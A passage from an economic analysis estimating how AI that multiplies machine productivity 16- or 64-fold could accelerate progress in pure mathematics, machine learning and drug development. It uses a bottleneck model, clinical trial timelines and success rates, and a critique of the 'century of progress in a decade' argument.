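Companies also take time to adapt. He and colleagues compare their results to the spread of office computers, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work. Measurements from 2026 may therefore miss part of what the same models will eventually add.

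The software figures are probably optimistic for the cancer laboratory, because a programmer can test a change in minutes and undo it if it fails, which nobody can do with a drug trial.

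## Worked estimates for mathematics, machine learning and drug development

Jones's model can turn a multiple of 16 or 64 into an estimate for a particular field if the multiple is clearly defined. Here, the multiple, N, is the factor by which AI raises machines' productivity per dollar at the tasks machines perform. Other definitions are possible. This one compares new machines with existing ones rather than with people, and it doesn't measure how clever the AI is.

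As before, machines start out doing half of the research tasks for a third of the budget, and the bottleneck parameter θ is −1. If people keep a share k of their present tasks and AI takes over the rest, then at first

gain = 1 / ((2 − k) / (3√N) + 2k/3)²

The first term represents machine work and shrinks as N rises. The second represents the work that people still do and doesn't depend on N. If people keep half of their tasks and N is 16, the two terms are 0.125 and 0.333, and progress is 4.8 times as fast. Raising N to 64 halves the first term but doesn't change the second, so the speedup rises only to 6.4 times.

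| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Gain at N = 16 | Gain at N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| 90% | 19.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 34 | 125 |
| All | 36 | 144 |

The gains in the last row are larger than N because machines are already cheaper than people at the tasks they do, and this advantage extends to the rest of the work once machines can do it. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on machines and $2 million on people, and machines start out four times as cost-effective as people. Machines could then do the people's work for $500,000, so the laboratory would get the same research for half the money. Doing more of the tasks that used to be expensive raises the gain from 2 to 2.25. If all the machines then become 16 times as productive, the gain is 16 × 2.25, or 36.

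If the maker's figure of 16 compares the AI with a person, the gains are smaller, because the AI is then four times as cost-effective as existing machines. It would speed up progress 2.9 times if it took over half of people's tasks, 6.8 times if it took over 90% and nine times if it took over all of them. An AI 64 times as cost-effective as a person would be 16 times as cost-effective as existing machines, so the N = 16 column applies.

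### Pure mathematics

Pure mathematics needs no experiments, so the 90% row seems reasonable, with gains of about 20 and 47. The remaining 10% would include deciding which problems matter and understanding the answers.

The starting point fits mathematics poorly because mathematicians spend little on machines. If machines did only 10% of the tasks at the start and accounted for 5% of spending, the gains in the 90% row would be 23 and 43, so the starting point makes little difference there. It matters more if AI takes over every task, because the gains would then be 64 and 256 instead of 36 and 144.

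The 90% figure is a judgement that depends partly on what mathematicians want. If they insisted on understanding every proof themselves, and if that and their other remaining work made up a quarter of their present tasks, the gains would fall to about 10 and 17.

### Machine learning

Suppose AI takes over 90% of people's tasks in machine learning, but half of today's machine work consists of experiments on chips that don't improve. The gains are then 8.2 and 11.8 instead of 20 and 47.

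The gains could be much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate in which salaries are only a third of the cost. If the rest all goes on experiments that AI can't make more productive, progress can be at most 2.25 times as fast, even if AI does all the other work for free.

The 50% row, with gains of 4.8 and 6.4, lies between these two cases. A company that found ways to test ideas on smaller models would do better. Both cases depend on companies being able to spend their savings on more chips at today's price. If they all tried to do so at once, the price would rise and the gains would be smaller.

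Researchers can measure part of the automated share directly. Jones describes PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best system scored 21%. If AI took over only 21% of people's tasks, the gains would be 2.5 and 3.0. Newer models can probably do more, but reproducing a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study.

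### Drug development

Companies test a new drug in people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests whether it is safe, Phase II whether it works, and Phase III whether it works in a larger group. The times and patient numbers in the table are averages from Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a study for the US health department. The success rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

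| Stage | Months until the next stage begins | Patients per trial | Share of drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31 | – | – |
| Phase I | 17 | 51 | 47% |
| Phase II | 27 | 235 | 28% |
| Phase III | 26 | 630 | 55% |
| Regulator's review | 16 | – | 92% |

The whole programme takes 9.8 years, of which trials take 5.8, even though companies often begin one phase before the previous one has finished. Rounded, that is ten years, including six years of trials that can't be shortened. Doing everything else 16 times as fast would cut the total to six years and three months, and doing it 64 times as fast would cut it to six years and three weeks. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the regulator also works 16 or 64 times as fast.

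Many programmes take longer than six years. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an executive at the research company IQVIA, clinical development alone took ten years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Patient enrolment time rose from 14.9 months to 16.3, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Better planning could shorten those gaps, and AI might find suitable patients sooner. These changes could bring a slow programme closer to six years, but they would not lower the six-year estimate itself.

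However, a laboratory can make faster progress if more or better candidates enter its trials, even if it doesn't finish any single drug much sooner. For drug development, the 25% row is a reasonable choice, with gains of 2.7 and 3.3. Sertkaya and Berger attribute 40% of the expected cost of a new drug to work before human trials, counting failures and the cost of tying up money for years. AI could take over much of the thinking in that work but would still need people for many of the experiments. If all the work before trials became free and the trials stayed the same, the model's limit would be 2.8. The gain of 3.3 is therefore slightly optimistic unless AI also helps with trials.

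Suppose a company gets one drug approved each year, and the number of drugs entering its trials each year suddenly rises 2.7-fold. For the next six years it still gets one approval a year, from trials already under way. After that it gets 2.7 a year, for a total of 17 in the first decade instead of ten. If the increase is 3.3-fold, the total is 19.

*Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of new testing methods, reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, the 2.7-fold and 3.3-fold gains would make up for about 13 and 15 years of decline.

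### Fewer failures and better questions

Trials are expensive, so a company may not be able to run 2.7 times as many. It could instead choose better drugs to test. Multiplying Norstella's four success rates shows that 6.7% of drugs entering Phase I reach the market. A company would need a success rate of 18% to get 2.7 times as many approvals from the same number of candidates, and 22% to get 3.3 times as many.

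A judge of drugs who never picked a failure would get 15 times as many approvals from the same number of candidates, so a quality multiple of 16 is impossible on this measure. The limit may be even lower, because Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) counted 274 approvals from 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large companies. That success rate of 13% leaves room for less than an eightfold gain. The success rates differ partly because Norstella counts each disease a drug might treat as a separate programme, while Schuhmacher and colleagues looked for each ingredient's first approval.

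Perfect judgement would achieve less when measured in money, because many failures happen early, when they are cheap. Sertkaya and Berger put the average cost per drug at about $7 million for Phase I and $89 million for Phase III. The review of testing methods estimates that failures account for about 75% of the cost of developing drugs, so avoiding all of them would bring four times as many drugs for the same budget.

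Some evidence suggests that AI already reduces early failures. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI, but that they did no better in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for cancer drugs, describes an earlier analysis with similar results: success rates were 80% to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II.

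The review's explanation is that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the biological idea behind it. AI seems to design molecules with good drug-like properties but doesn't yet choose better biological ideas. Both analyses cover few drugs, and the companies that use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect success. Most of Roland's programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target.

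If every company raised its Phase I success rate from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, approvals per candidate would rise 1.6-fold. A 2.7-fold rise would also require raising the Phase II rate from 28% to about 47%, and a 3.3-fold rise would require raising it to 58%. Improving Phase II that much would require asking better questions, such as which protein drives a disease. A company could design 64 excellent molecules against the wrong protein and see all of them fail in Phase II.

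AI can also produce results that people would never have reached in practice because no one would have paid for the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to find the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year. However, AlphaFold alone hasn't made drug design much faster.

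### Which assumption matters most

In the model, these estimates depend most on the share of people's tasks that AI takes over. Each cell in the table below gives the gain at N = 16, then at N = 64. A θ of −0.5 is the weaker bottleneck that Jones also considers, and −3 is what Demirer and colleagues estimated for software.

| Bottleneck parameter (θ) | AI takes over 25% | AI takes over 50% | AI takes over 90% |
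|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 and 4.5 | 6.7 and 10.4 | 31 and 88 |
| −1 | 2.7 and 3.3 | 4.8 and 6.4 | 20 and 47 |
| −3 | 2.2 and 2.4 | 3.4 and 4.0 | 13 and 23 |

Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 25% to 90% multiplies the gain by 6 to 19. Weakening the bottleneck from −3 to −0.5 multiplies it by 1.5 to 4. Going from N = 16 to N = 64 multiplies it by 1.1 to 3, and the effect is large only when AI does most of the work. So when a laboratory compares two AI systems, how many of its tasks each can do usually matters more than how well each does them.

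### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. They define a century of progress as 100 years of improvement at the recent rate, which they put at 1.25% a year.

This estimate uses the same growth equation as Erdil and colleagues, with a parallel exponent (λ) of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump about 21-fold. It then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find. After ten years, research effort is about 620 times what it was before the jump.

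A single 16-fold or 64-fold increase in thinking would fall well short of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort, to allow for experiments and equipment. Progress is then 4.3 times as fast at first with 16 times the thinking, and 8.9 times as fast with 64 times. If research otherwise kept growing by 4% a year, their equation gives about 31 years of progress in the decade with 16 times the thinking, and about 47 years with 64 times.

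They estimate a century of progress because they expect AI to keep improving well past 64 times human capability. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress, before allowing for experiments and equipment.

They also assume that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, but in Jones's model it can't. If physical work takes 30% of the budget and θ is −1, unlimited thinking makes progress at most 11 times as fast, and rising difficulty would soon reduce that gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best possible experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. But a simulation helps only if it is accurate, and the Phase II results suggest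 that AI can't yet reliably predict whether a drug will work.

In a footnote, they test a more pessimistic equation, in which each tenfold rise in research effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then increases growth to 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% that is ten times the normal rate in their example. They accept that this makes the case for a century of progress in a decade unclear, especially if ideas get harder to find.

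The two sides agree that mathematics will speed up more than drug development, but disagree about how progress in each field contributes to overall progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in some fields can make up for slow ones. They admit the economic effect is less simple, because a field can shrink as a share of the economy when its products become cheap. Jones thinks slow fields hold back the whole economy, much as slow tasks hold back a project. He gives the example of health, where the failure of any one organ can be fatal.

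At N = 64, the gains of 47, 6.4 and 3.3 in the three fields have a simple average of 19, well above the tenfold acceleration needed for a century of progress in a decade. If slow fields hold back the rest with a θ of −1, the combined gain is 6.2. At N = 16, the simple average is 9.1 and the combined gain is 4.8.
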